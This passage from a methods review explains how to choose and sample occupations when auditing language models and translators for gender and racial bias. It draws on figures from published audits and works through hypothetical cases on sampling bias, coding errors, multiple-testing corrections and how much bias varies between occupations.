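Some mappings are odd. *How far can bias go?* (2024) puts "homemaker" in building and grounds cleaning, although homemaking is unpaid and so outside the SOC, and puts "restaurateur" in installation, maintenance and repair.

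### Choosing jobs likely to show bias

Auditors sometimes pick jobs where common stereotypes or a pilot test lead them to expect a disparity. This is a sensible way to look for a model's worst failures, but the average disparity across those jobs will be higher than the average across all occupations.

In a hypothetical example, a model's true gaps across 100 occupations average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. An auditor runs a pilot with few prompts, which adds random error with the same standard deviation. The auditor then keeps the ten occupations with the largest measured gaps in favour of men.

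| What the auditor calculates | Average gap in favour of men |
|---|---|
| Pilot result for the ten chosen occupations | About 10 points |
| New, much larger test of the same ten | About 5 points |
| True average for all 100 | 0 points |

The second test gives a lower figure because some of the ten were picked partly by luck. This figure is accurate for those ten occupations but still 5 points too high for all 100, and running more prompts on the same ten would not correct the error.

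Convenience can have a similar effect even when no one expects a particular result. Roy and colleagues used public recruitment material for jobs in information technology, legal services, healthcare operations, medicine and education. They found no statistically significant effect of surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes. The finding is useful for these sectors, but the audit left out factory, driving and domestic work.

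### From 284 titles to 15

The study by Gadhia and colleagues, from October 2026, combines most of these rules, and the paper describes each step clearly enough to follow.

They started with 284 titles compiled by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues (2018). They then used the international ISCO-08 classification to remove entries that are not employment, such as "student", "retiree" and "housewife", and illicit or non-standard ones, such as "assassin" and "mobster".

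Gadhia and colleagues studied OLMo 3, a model whose developer has published its training data, including about 2.1 million examples that teach it to follow instructions. They next kept only the job titles that appear at least 500 times in those examples, which left 84 titles, or 30% of the original list.

To choose the final 15, the researchers sorted the candidate titles by the share of workers who were women in the 2025 US labour statistics and selected from across the range. They also used a pilot in which the base model (the version before any instruction training) wrote about workers whose gender the prompts didn't specify. Five of the final titles are in health, education or office work: nurse, doctor, teacher, professor and secretary. Four are manual or kitchen jobs: carpenter, mechanic, gardener and chef. The other six are engineer, programmer, scientist, entrepreneur, author and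 artist.

The paper calls this last selection random, but it also depended on the pilot and the statistics. A reader would need to know each title's chance of selection to estimate a result for all 84 titles from these 15.

The researchers sort the 15 jobs into three groups: those that are mostly male in both the statistics and the model's output, those that are mostly female in both, and those that are mostly male in the statistics but mostly female in the output. No group contains jobs that are mostly female in the statistics but mostly male in the output.

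The 15 titles belong to 12 of the 23 SOC major groups. None is in sales, production, transportation or healthcare support, so the list omits retail salespersons, factory workers, truck drivers and home health aides. To get benchmarks, Gadhia and colleagues matched "engineer", "scientist" and "teacher" to entire major groups, and "entrepreneur" to the leftover category "managers, all other".

The researchers acknowledge that using the pilot may have overrepresented jobs for which the model leans towards women. But they also ran the base model on all 84 titles, and for nearly all of them it gave a higher share of women than the labour statistics do. This makes it unlikely that the choice of 15 created the lean towards women, although the choice could still have affected the lean's size.

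The check doesn't cover the study's main finding, which is about the change after the base stage. By the end of training, the odds that the model assumed a woman were 3.14 times the base model's. That figure comes from the 15 titles alone, and the other 69 might show a larger or smaller change.

### The case for a short list

Some tests need people to write and check every prompt. Rudinger and colleagues wrote two sentence templates for each occupation in Winogender and turned them into 720 sentences. Ten people then judged each sentence, and the majority agreed with the intended answer for 718 of the 720, so when a program gets a sentence wrong, the wording is unlikely to be the reason. Doing the same for 867 occupations would take 1,734 templates and 104,040 human judgements.

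Realistic hiring tests can also require expert knowledge. Roy and colleagues had 15 specialists review the job descriptions and compare résumés that differed in their qualifications. The specialists' agreement with the intended order averaged 81%. At the same ratio of specialists to jobs, 867 jobs would require more than 900 specialists.

The work involved is a weaker reason to test only some occupations when the same prompt works for any job. Filling OccuGender's 50 templates with all 867 occupations would produce 43,350 prompts per model, well below the 121,600 decisions that Bone and colleagues collected from each model they tested. An auditor would still have to find a natural title for each occupation, but that is much less work than writing new prompts.

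Gadhia and colleagues had a better reason to keep their list short. One of their measures is how much the stories vary across repeated responses to the same prompt. When the prompt did not state a gender, they collected 20 stories for each combination of job, education, training stage and randomness setting. Spreading the same total number of stories over 84 jobs would have left only three or four per combination, too few to measure variety well. Keeping all 20 would have required 5.6 times as much computing.

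Short lists also make models easier to compare. Chen and colleagues asked models directly about the gender of workers in OccuGender's male-dominated jobs. Meta's Llama-2-7B, from 2023, gave male answers a probability of 73.5%, and Llama-3-8B, from 2024, gave them 84.4%. Because both models got the same jobs and prompts, these figures can be used to compare them on those jobs, but the difference could be smaller, or go the other way, on others.

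Ko and colleagues replaced "sheriff" with "police officer" and "attendant" with "flight attendant". The new titles are clearer, but with even these small changes, averages are no longer exactly comparable with earlier WinoBias results.

A few occupations are enough to show that bias exists, because no result for other occupations could undo that finding. In Winogender, changing only the pronoun's gender changed one older program's answer in 68% of sentence pairs.

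A pass is much less informative than a failure. Zhao and colleagues reduced one program's gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences from 26.6 points to 1.1 on the harder half of WinoBias, and two of their three programs ended up passing the test. Yet they note that the test can show that a program is biased but may not be able to show that it is unbiased. Rudinger and colleagues make the same point about Winogender. A vendor whose product passes either test can say that it found no large gap on the job titles tested, but not that the product is unbiased.

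Extreme occupations are also efficient for estimating a straight-line trend, such as how much a model's gap changes as the share of women rises. The precision of the slope depends on how far the occupations are from the average share of women, after squaring each distance and adding them up:

| 40 occupations | Typical distance from the average | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| At OccuGender's two extremes | 41.8 points | About 69,900 |
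| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% women | 28.9 points | About 33,300 |

If each job's result is equally noisy, an auditor would need 84 evenly spread occupations to match the precision of 40 extreme ones. But extreme occupations have this advantage only if the trend is straight. Two clusters of jobs can't show whether the trend bends between them, so it makes sense to include some mixed occupations. When Ko and colleagues surveyed people about the same kinds of choices, they divided the job titles into ten bands by share of women and drew from across the bands.

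A real trend can also be a poor guide to a particular job. The correlation between Winogender's results and the share of women in each occupation was 0.55 for one program and 0.31 for the other two, so a straight line explains about 30% of the variation for the first and 10% for the others. Women were 38.5% of managers in the labour statistics that Rudinger and colleagues used, but none of the three programs ever matched a female pronoun to "manager".

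## Testing whole classifications and large sets of job advertisements

Auditors who test more than a hundred or so occupations have either put every entry of an official list into a short sentence or collected real job advertisements in bulk. With a list, they know in advance which occupations they will cover, but the prompts are artificial. Advertisements are more realistic, but even hundreds of thousands of them can leave out many occupations.

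### One sentence for every entry in a list

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, took occupations from the official statistics of four countries: 235 from France, 415 from Norway, 325 from the United Kingdom and 314 from the United States. They tested ten masked language models, an older kind of model that fills in a hidden word. In sentences like "The aunt works as a plumber" (an invented example), they hid the words for the person and recorded the probability of each of 28 options, such as "she", "the brother" and "the uncles". With six phrases for having a job, this made 168 sentences per occupation for Norwegian, or 69,720 in total for that language.

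For each occupation, they averaged the probabilities of the female words and of the male words and turned the two averages into shares. If the averages are 0.03 and 0.02, the shares are 60% and 40%. They then calculated two scores for each model:

- The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which both shares are between 45% and 55%.
- The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model and the official statistics put in the same category: mostly female, mostly male or balanced.

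On the US list, the smaller version of BERT, a model from 2018, scored 17% on the normative measure and 43% on the descriptive one. RoBERTa, another older model, scored less than half a point lower on the descriptive measure, and all its matches were occupations held mostly by women. It had almost certainly leaned female for the whole list, so its score was just the percentage of US occupations that are mostly female. The two French models had the opposite pattern, with all their matches in mostly male occupations. Testing a long list of occupations doesn't correct for the fact that a model can earn such a score by giving the same answer every time.

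These models are now outdated, but later ones also lean towards women overall. Chen and colleagues found that in the stories about 106 occupations, the median share of male characters was below 20% for every model they tested.

The US list is also incomplete. Its 314 occupations make up at most 36% of those in the SOC, because Touileb and colleagues used only occupations with published gender percentages.

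*How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) has the same limit, though it uses a longer list. Hungarian has one pronoun, "ő", for both "he" and "she", so a program that translates "ő egy orvos" ("he or she is a doctor") into English has to pick a gender. Farkas and Németh started from FEOR, the Hungarian classification of occupations, and split its broader categories to get 742 job titles. They left out obscure positions, religious occupations and titles that already indicate a gender, such as "színésznő" (actress). They put each title into the same sentence and translated the sentences with Google Translate in April 2020.

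For 35% of the occupations, the program used the pronoun of the gender with fewer workers in the Hungarian census. It wrote "he" 67% of the time when most workers were women, and "she" 14% of the time when most were men.

A program that gives one pronoun per sentence can't reproduce a workforce that is 60% women, so Farkas and Németh compared it with the best possible one-pronoun translator. For statisticians, 73% of whom were women in Hungary, "she" misrepresents 27% of workers and "he" 73%. Google Translate wrote "he", which gives it a bias score of (73 − 27)/27, or 1.7. The score grows very quickly when an occupation is nearly all one gender. If 99% of workers were women, "he" would score 98. Among the biased translations, the median score was about 1 and the highest was 173, so a few very segregated occupations can dominate an average.

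When the researchers switched to US statistics, they had percentages for only 239 categories. The number of healthcare categories they could compare fell from 28 with Hungarian figures to 23 with US figures, while in crafts and light industry it fell from 23 to 6. Some of this comes from differences between the two classifications.

The most complete list of occupations so far is in *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024), which did not test for demographic bias. The study asked GPT-4 to rate the prestige and social value of 576 job titles, covering all 436 ISCO-08 categories, and four other roles, such as student and retiree. It collected 50 ratings of each title and role on each scale, 58,000 in total, and compared them with ratings from 2,429 people in the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value.

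Auditors could copy two of this study's methods. Before using the job titles, the researchers asked British people what someone in each job does, and replaced any title that at least 10 of 50 people misunderstood. They also reported results by major group, which showed that the correlation for prestige fell to 0.68 among clerical support workers. Some of the largest disagreements between GPT-4 and people were about new digital jobs and stigmatised jobs, which short lists tend to omit.

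### A forced choice for 332,044 Indian advertisements

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used English-language postings from July 2020 to November 2022 on an Indian government job portal. They gave six open models the title and description from each posting and asked them to choose between Mr. X and Ms. X, who were equally qualified. The female callback rate is the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which the model chose Ms. X.

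The researchers then reversed the order of the two names. The last column averages the two results.

| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

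Ministral almost always chose whichever applicant came first, which is why it looks like the most biased model against women in the first column. Qwen's preference for men hardly changed with the order, so it is much better evidence of gender bias. The researchers found this difference by changing the prompt, and testing more postings would not have revealed it. They used Llama 3.1 for their detailed analysis partly because its results were stable.

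To compare occupations, they needed a SOC code for each advertisement. They used a program that turns a whole text, instead of a single word, into an embedding of 768 numbers. They ran it on every advertisement and on a summary of each occupation based on O*NET, including its titles, main tasks and required knowledge. They then gave each advertisement the code of the occupation whose summary had the most similar embedding.

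With these codes, they calculated an index of dissimilarity, which measures how differently a model distributes men and women across occupations. Here is an invented example with 100 postings for nurses and 100 for drivers:

| Occupation | Women chosen | Men chosen | Share of all women chosen | Share of all men chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60 | 40 | 75% | 33.3% |
| Driver | 20 | 80 | 25% | 66.7% |

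The shares differ by 41.7 points in each row. Adding the two differences and halving the total gives an index of 41.7%. An index of 0% means men and women have the same distribution across occupations, and 100% means no occupation has both. The index does not measure the average gap, so a model that chose women for 10% of the postings in every occupation would score 0%.

In the original order, the index ran from 8% for Llama 3.1 to 50% for Ministral. Ministral's figure needs some care because the model chose women for only about 4,600 postings, and 3,338 advertisements explicitly asked for a woman. The researchers note that the model tended to choose women only when the employer had asked for one, so the index largely reflects which employers asked. Chance also raises the index, since 4,600 choices falling at random across 500 equally common occupations would still produce an index of about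 13%.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women half the time, which makes the comparison between models fairer. The index then ranged from about 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma.

For Llama 3.1, women received 31% of the recommendations in construction and extraction, a gap of about 38 points in favour of men, and almost 50% in personal care and service, where the gap was close to zero. The correlation between the model's female callback rate and how often employers asked for women was 0.84 across major groups and 0.48 across detailed occupations. Some of the drop may come from small samples and wrong codes, but it also suggests that a major group's result is a weak guide to any one occupation in it.

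### Fourteen models and 6,007 American postings

Gao and colleagues drew their postings from a commercial database and matched them to the mix of large companies in an earlier field experiment on human employers. They selected entry-level jobs by searching job titles for words such as "analyst", "associate", "coordinator" and "assistant". For each posting they created four pairs of applications that differed only in the name, and asked for a yes or no on each.

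The fourteen models came out between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured White names, and it favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four had no clear gap. The researchers tested twelve of the later models for gender bias, and ten significantly favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

The direction did change for these models and this prompt, but the "before" side is a single model. A change of task can also reverse the result. Both studies tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which favoured men by about 18 points on the Indian advertisements and women by 0.84 on the American postings. The two audits differ in country, in how they indicate gender and in whether the model must choose between two people, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

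The American prompt also contained much less about the job. It gave the company, title, place and date but no description of the work, so the test is closer to a title template than the word "postings" suggests.

Gao and colleagues do not report how many occupations the 6,007 postings cover or the gap for any single occupation. They computed their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the postings, which shows how much the average might change with another set of postings from the same pool. The intervals do not show how much the average might change if occupations missing from that pool were added.

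### Why many postings can mean few occupations

The main text of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's paper doesn't report how many SOC codes its 332,044 postings cover. The number can be at most 867, the total in the system. About 93% of the postings were in services, 6% in manufacturing, 0.5% (roughly 1,700) in construction and 0.2% (roughly 700) in agriculture. Some of the construction and agriculture postings were probably for accountants or sales staff at businesses in those sectors.

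Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) audited human employers in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*. In 2016 and 2017, they sent 36,880 fictitious applications to 9,220 job advertisements across the United States. They report that the advertisements covered 175 detailed occupations, which is at most 20% of those in the SOC.

| Major group | Share of advertisements | Detailed occupations |
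|---|---|---|
| Sales | 36% | 16 |
| Office and administrative support | 27% | 35 |
| Business and financial operations | 21% | 27 |
| Management | 10% | 21 |
| All other groups | about 6% | 76 |

The 76 occupations in the last row share about 550 advertisements, an average of about seven each. Doubling the sample from the same source would mostly add more advertisements for sales and office jobs.

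The applicants were new graduates, so the researchers sensibly searched six categories on a job board, including banking, insurance and marketing, and excluded jobs that required a licence or long experience. These choices made the applications believable but removed most manual and medical work. The omission could matter, because gaps differed even among the occupational groups they tested. Black men were 5.1 percentage points less likely than White men to get a callback in management, compared with 1.7 points in office and administrative support.

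Keyword filters remove occupations less visibly. A search for "associate" and "assistant" will find sales associates and dental assistants but miss "welder", "cashier" and "registered nurse", unless other keywords match them. It may also include "associate attorney", which most people would not call an entry-level job. An auditor can check a filter by running it on the official list of job titles and counting the occupations with no matching title.

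### When software assigns the wrong code

The software that large studies use to assign occupation codes to advertisements can make many mistakes. *Standard Occupation Classifier* (2025) describes an earlier method that gave the correct four-digit code for 53% of newspaper advertisements. Another method agreed with the UK statistics office's system 91% of the time, but only on three-digit codes and only for advertisements that the official system could label confidently. Gnehm and Clematide (2025), in *Improving Occupational ISCO Classification of Multilingual Swiss Job Postings*, attribute the difficulty to unreliable training labels, differences in language and specialist vocabulary.

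Language models can also assign occupation codes, but they sometimes produce codes that don't exist or that belong to an older version of the classification. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) describes a method that looks up such codes in conversion tables and, if that fails, substitutes the occupation whose title shares the most words. This guarantees a valid code, but not necessarily the correct one.

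Coding errors usually make the differences between occupations look smaller. Suppose the true gap is +9 points for warehouse workers and zero for office clerks. If 20% of the advertisements coded as warehouse work are really for clerks, the measured warehouse gap will be +7.2 points.

Errors can also exaggerate differences, because the model being audited reads the same words as the matching program. For example, an advertisement for a driver might mention caring for elderly passengers. Those words could lead the program to classify the job as personal care and also make the model more likely to choose a woman. Postings on which the model favours women would then accumulate under the personal care code.

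Coding errors distort the results most for rare occupations. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 advertisements, ten are for animal scientists, and the program codes all ten correctly. It also gives that code by mistake to one in every thousand of the rest, or about 100 advertisements. The audit then appears to have tested animal scientists quite thoroughly, with about 110 advertisements, but 91% of these are for other jobs.

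It helps if the software can leave an advertisement uncoded when no code fits well. The nearest-match method that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used gives every advertisement a code, however poor the match. The program that Braun and colleagues used also scored the quality of each match. They left out 248 of their original 9,468 advertisements because they could not assign a detailed code, and they found that giving more weight to the better matches did not change their results much. An auditor should also have people check a random sample of advertisements under each code, because overall accuracy can be good even when almost all the advertisements under some codes are misclassified.

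### Breadth against realism

A short template is the best way to isolate the effect of a job title, because every occupation gets the same words and any difference between two occupations comes from their titles. But the template's wording can still affect results across the whole list. Farkas and Németh found that starting the Hungarian sentence with a capital letter, or leaving out the word for "a", could change the pronoun in the English translation.

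Real advertisements include details that templates leave out, such as travel and working hours. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that Llama 3.1 tended to recommend men for jobs with travel or night shifts and women for jobs with flexible hours. Individual words in the advertisements explained about half of the variation in the model's probability of choosing a woman. The gender gap can therefore differ considerably between two advertisements for the same occupation, and a test that uses only the job title can't detect that difference.

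Advertisements also mix the effect of the occupation with the effect of how employers write about it. The jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women paid about 3% less overall, but about 3% more when the researchers used occupation codes to compare jobs in the same occupation and state. The difference disappeared when the researchers also controlled for characteristics such as whether the job was full-time or an internship.

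Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a useful compromise in *Bias in the Tails*. They filled in anonymised job histories with standard task descriptions from O*NET. For each occupation code, they chose one title that workers really use, checked a subset by hand, and used that title throughout. This gave them 1,073 résumés with 232 job titles, about 27% of the SOC. They then searched three job boards for the latest title on each résumé and kept up to three close matches.

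Four models from 2024 wrote 982,656 summaries of these résumés under different names. The factual parts stayed largely the same, but the sentence judging how well the applicant suited the job varied more. This variation came mainly from a small number of extreme cases and did not consistently favour any group, so an average gap would have missed most of it.

The method still loses occupations. Nghiem and colleagues started with about 3,000 job histories, and 2,413 remained after they converted the codes from the European system to the American one. They dropped more by requiring at least two jobs and enough task descriptions. Job histories that are easy to convert may differ from the others, so the 232 titles are not a random sample.

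### False alarms in 867 tests

Suppose a model has no gap in any occupation, and an auditor tests all 867 separately at the 5% level. Each test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, so the auditor should expect about 43 (867 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the number will usually be between 31 and 56. A journalist could pick the ten largest and write a convincing story about bias in those occupations.

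The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues applied it to their fourteen models, so each racial gap needed a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no gap) below 0.0036 instead of 0.05. Grok 4.1 Fast, with a p-value of 0.019, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one of 0.041, missed this stricter threshold, so their gaps no longer counted as significant.

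With 867 occupations, the significance threshold falls to about 0.00006. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real gaps much harder to detect. To keep the same chance of detecting a given gap, the auditor needs about three times as many prompts per occupation.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 0.05 times its rank divided by 867. For the 100th smallest, the threshold is 0.0058. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold and flags that occupation and all those ranked before it. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the flagged occupations will be false alarms.

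The table compares the three rules in a hypothetical audit of the 867 occupations. In this audit, 87 occupations have a real gap, all of the same size, and an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting each gap.

| Rule | Real gaps found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each test | about 70 | about 39 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | about 34 | about 2 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | about 10 | almost always none |

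A company deciding which occupations to investigate may be fine using the first rule if it retests the 109 flagged occupations with new prompts. Retesting at the 5% level would leave about two of the 39 false alarms. Bonferroni is safer for a public claim that a tool discriminates in a particular occupation. Estimates that pool information across occupations are another option.

None of these rules shows whether a gap is large enough to matter. Nghiem and colleagues found statistically significant differences in the length of summaries, but the largest was 0.71 of a word or punctuation mark, in summaries containing roughly 100 of them. With enough prompts, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Before running the test, the auditor should decide on the smallest gap worth reporting.

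### A design for a limited budget

An auditor who can't run a realistic test on every occupation can run a short test on all of them and a realistic one on a random sample. For a hiring tool, the short test should have the model make a hiring decision, such as a yes or no on a three-line application. A pronoun test would take less effort, but it measures a different kind of bias.

With 200 pairs of applications for each of 867 occupations, the short test needs 346,800 prompts. At the speed Bone and colleagues reported for their audit, that would take about three days on one graphics processor. If the model's answers differ within pairs as often as in the bank teller example, each gap will have a margin of error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to find very large gaps and to compare major groups, but not to show that any single occupation is free of bias.

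Suppose there is enough money to test 100 occupations realistically. A simple random sample might include none from a small major group, so it is better to draw separately within each group:

1. Draw three occupations at random from each of the 23 major groups, which uses 69 of the 100. With only one per group, the auditor could not see how much occupations within a group differ.
2. Draw the other 31 at random from the groups where the buyer will use the tool. For the hospital group, these would include healthcare, office support, and transportation and material moving, which covers warehouse work.
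3. If one or two occupations account for most applications, test them in any case and count them separately. Nursing and warehouse work made up 90% of the hospital's applications, so leaving them to chance would be foolish.

Drawing extra occupations from some groups gives those groups too much influence on a simple average, so the auditor has to weight the results. For example, an auditor might test three occupations from one group of 60, where the average gap is +6 points, and 15 from another group of 60, where it is zero. The simple average over the 18 is +1. Each tested occupation represents 20 occupations in the first group but only 4 in the second. Weighting by those numbers gives an average of +3, which is right for two groups of equal size.

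For each sampled occupation, the auditor then finds about ten real advertisements and tests 50 pairs of full applications on each. This adds 100,000 longer prompts. Searching for advertisements by occupation avoids most of the coding problem, since a person only has to confirm that each of the 1,000 advertisements matches its occupation. At five minutes each, that is about two weeks of work.

The short test can also correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose the average gap on the short test is +1.0 for all 867 occupations but +1.4 for the sampled ones, after weighting. The sample then happens to contain occupations for which the model favours men slightly more than usual. If the realistic test gives an average of +3.4, and the realistic gap rises by one point for every point on the short test, the corrected estimate is +3.0. If the results of the two tests are unrelated, the auditor should keep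 the +3.4 and not use the short test to judge the occupations outside the sample.

The auditor may also want to run a realistic test on the occupations with the largest gaps on the short test. The auditor should leave those results out of the average unless the occupations were also in the random sample, because choosing occupations for their large gaps would raise the average.

Some of the sampled occupations will be hard to test, for example because there are no current advertisements for them or because their official name is a leftover category that no employer uses. Replacing them with easier occupations would bring back purposive selection. The auditor can instead write an advertisement from the O*NET task list, the way Nghiem and colleagues built their résumés, and mark the result as less realistic. If that is also impossible, the published results should list the occupation as drawn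 but not tested.

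## Measuring how much bias varies between occupations

If a model had the same gap in every occupation, an auditor could test bank tellers and would then know the gap for roofers too. The between-occupation spread, which is the standard deviation of the true gap across occupations, measures how far a real model is from that uniformity. Any audit that records its results by occupation can estimate this spread.

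### Subtracting the noise

Measured gaps vary more than true gaps because each measurement includes some random error from the limited number of prompts. To estimate how much the true gaps vary, the auditor takes the variance of the measured gaps (their standard deviation squared) and subtracts the part due to this error.

The invented table adds seven jobs to the bank teller example. Each job has 200 pairs of applications, and a positive gap favours men.

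| Occupation | Measured gap | Distance from the average | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | +9 | +7 | 49 |
| Bank tellers | +6 | +4 | 16 |
| Bus drivers | +4 | +2 | 4 |
| Security guards | +4 | +2 | 4 |
| Accountants | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Editors | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Dental assistants | −3 | −5 | 25 |
| Preschool teachers | −5 | −7 | 49 |
| Average or total | +2 | | 152 |

1. Divide 152 by 7, which is one less than the number of occupations. The variance of the measured gaps is 21.7.
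2. Work out the noise. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the teller gap is about 2.5 points, and its square is 6.3. Assume the other jobs are equally noisy. If they aren't, average the squared standard errors.
3. Subtract 6.3 from 21.7 to get 15.4, and take the square root. The estimated spread is 3.9 points.

Without the subtraction, the estimate would have been 4.7 points. The difference is modest here, but it grows quickly with fewer prompts. With 50 pairs per job, the measured gaps would typically have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, even though the true spread would still be 3.9.

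When the subtraction gives a negative number, the auditor reports a spread of zero. A zero means noise alone could explain the differences between the measured gaps, but the true gaps may still differ by less than the audit could detect.

Eight occupations give only a rough estimate of how much bias varies between occupations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the data in the table fit any spread from about 1.8 to 9 points. Forty occupations with the same variance would narrow that range to between 2.9 and 5.4 points. More prompts per occupation would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few occupations.

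The calculation also removes only the noise from repeating one prompt. If one wording happens to favour men for roofing jobs and women for preschool jobs, an auditor who used only that wording would count its effect as a real difference between the occupations. Testing each job with several wordings shows how much of the spread remains when the wording changes.

### Opposite gaps that cancel out

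An average gap near zero is compatible with a large spread. Suppose a hiring tool has a gap of +8 points in every occupation where 10% of workers are women, and −8 points in every occupation where 90% are. Three auditors each test ten occupations:

| Mostly male occupations tested | Mostly female occupations tested | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | +4.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −4.8 |

Three auditors tested the same tool and measured every gap correctly, but one reports bias against women, one reports bias against men, and one finds no bias on average. In the middle row, the gaps have a standard deviation of more than 8 points.

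Averaging the absolute gaps would prevent this cancellation, but noise would then count as bias. With 200 pairs per job, a tool with no true gap in any job would still have a measured average absolute gap of about 2 points.

Experiments on human employers show a similar pattern. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 US experiments from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 fictitious applications. They found no statistically significant gender discrimination overall, but the gender make-up of an occupation predicted the bias. In Sweden, Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna (2021), in *Gender discrimination in hiring*, sent more than 3,200 applications for jobs in 15 occupations. The positive response rate was almost 5 percentage points higher for women than for men. The difference came from female-dominated occupations, where men were about half as likely as women to get a positive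 response. There was no significant difference in male-dominated or mixed occupations.

The broadest evidence comes from *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023), which reanalysed 57 experiments. Women did better in 37 of them and men in the other 20. On average, women did better by 1.2 points, but Galos and Coppock consider this figure of little interest because its sign depends on which jobs researchers happened to study.

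They therefore reanalyzed the data from each experiment, estimating the effect of being a woman separately for each occupation. They matched each occupation to the share of its workers who were women, using figures from the International Labour Organization, and combined the results. Women were at a disadvantage in male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in female-dominated ones. The pattern held for applicants from both majority and minority groups.

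Single experiments had often missed this because they were too small. In one early study of 65 restaurant jobs in New York, women were 12.3 points behind men, with a standard error of 8.4 points. That estimate is too noisy to establish even the direction of the effect, let alone how it differs between kinds of restaurant job.

The same subtraction of noise works on these experiments. For 17 of the effects listed in Galos and Coppock's *Supplementary Materials for Gender composition predicts gender bias* (2023), the variance is 19.0 and the average squared standard error is 6.4, which leaves 12.6, or a spread of about 3.5 points. The spread across all 57 is probably 3 points or less, judging by the standard error of the overall average. The experiments also took place in different countries and decades, so occupation explains only part of the spread.

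Park and Oh object that pooling countries with different labour markets makes the effect of occupation hard to isolate, so they limited their own analysis to the United States. They still found that gender make-up mattered. The corrections in *Errata On Galos and Coppock (2023)* are minor and do not change the paper's conclusions.

The pattern may also have changed over time. A meta-analysis by Schaerer and colleagues (2023) found that bias against women in stereotypically male and mixed jobs disappeared around 2009 and may have slightly reversed, while bias against men in stereotypically female jobs stayed stable. The 312 scientists asked to predict the results overestimated how much bias against women would persist. Auditors therefore have reason not to rely on their own expectations about where bias will be.

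None of this shows how language models behave, but Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found a similar pattern in models' choices for Indian job advertisements. The share of women in an occupation is therefore a sensible thing to check first.

### Forty-one occupations and four models

Van der Linden and colleagues conducted one of the most detailed studies of how a model's output varies by occupation. They chose 41 occupations with at least 50,000 US workers each, taking most of them from an earlier audit of Google image search. They renamed or replaced occupations whose official categories had changed since that audit. For each occupation, they used the same one-line prompt to ask GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for a profile of a worker in the United States. Each profile had seven fields, including gender, ethnicity and salary. They generated more than 1.5 million profiles and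 compared them with the 2023 labour statistics.

They distinguish a shift, in which the model adds or removes women across all occupations, from exaggeration, in which it makes mostly male jobs more male and mostly female jobs more female. To measure both, they fitted an S-shaped curve for each model, relating the share of women in its profiles to their share in the statistics. The curve's height at the median occupation, where about 36% of workers are women, gives the shift, and its steepness gives the exaggeration.

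Here are three points on the curves for two of the models, calculated from the published coefficients:

| Women in the labour statistics | Women in GPT-4's profiles | Women in Gemini 2.5's profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4% | 9% |
| 36% | 47% | 28% |
| 56% | 95% | 61% |

At the median occupation, GPT-4 shifts about 11 percentage points towards women, but this figure can be far off for other occupations. On the same curve, the model gives 12 points too few women to an occupation that is 16% female and 39 points too many to one that is 56% female. Gemini's curve is flatter, so its errors are smaller in all three cases.

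The shifts for DeepSeek and Mistral were also towards women, by 9.1 and 6.9 points, while Gemini's was 7.6 points away from them. When the researchers fitted one curve to all four models together, it showed a shift of 6.1 points away from women, which is not typical of the four models, since three of them shifted towards women. The combined result may be so close to Gemini's because the fitting method gives less weight to points far from the curve.

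The curves also fail to capture much of the variation between occupations. In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, or 16%, most of the profiles were of one gender while most real workers were of the other. Chefs are the clearest case. Women make up 23% of chefs in the statistics, and the curves for GPT-4 and Gemini would predict 11% and 14% in those models' profiles, but women were the majority of chefs in all four models' profiles. An auditor who knew the trend and the share of women among real chefs would still have predicted the wrong majority.

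The results for race vary as much. On average, the share of Hispanic workers was 17 percentage points above the statistics, but it was about 48 points above for housekeepers and 92 points above for Mistral's nurse practitioners. The share of Asian workers was 12 points above on average and 87 points above for Mistral's biologists. The share of White workers was 31 points below on average, and the share of Black workers was 9 points below.

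Van der Linden and colleagues do not report the between-occupation spread as a single figure. Noise would hardly affect it, because with 10,000 profiles per occupation, the gap between the shares of men and women has a standard error of at most 1 point, or about 3 points for DeepSeek, which produced 1,000 per occupation. The spread must be large, because the models usually gave nearly all the workers in an occupation the same gender. A model that made every worker male in half of the occupations and female in the other half would have an average gap of zero and a spread of about 100 points, the largest possible.

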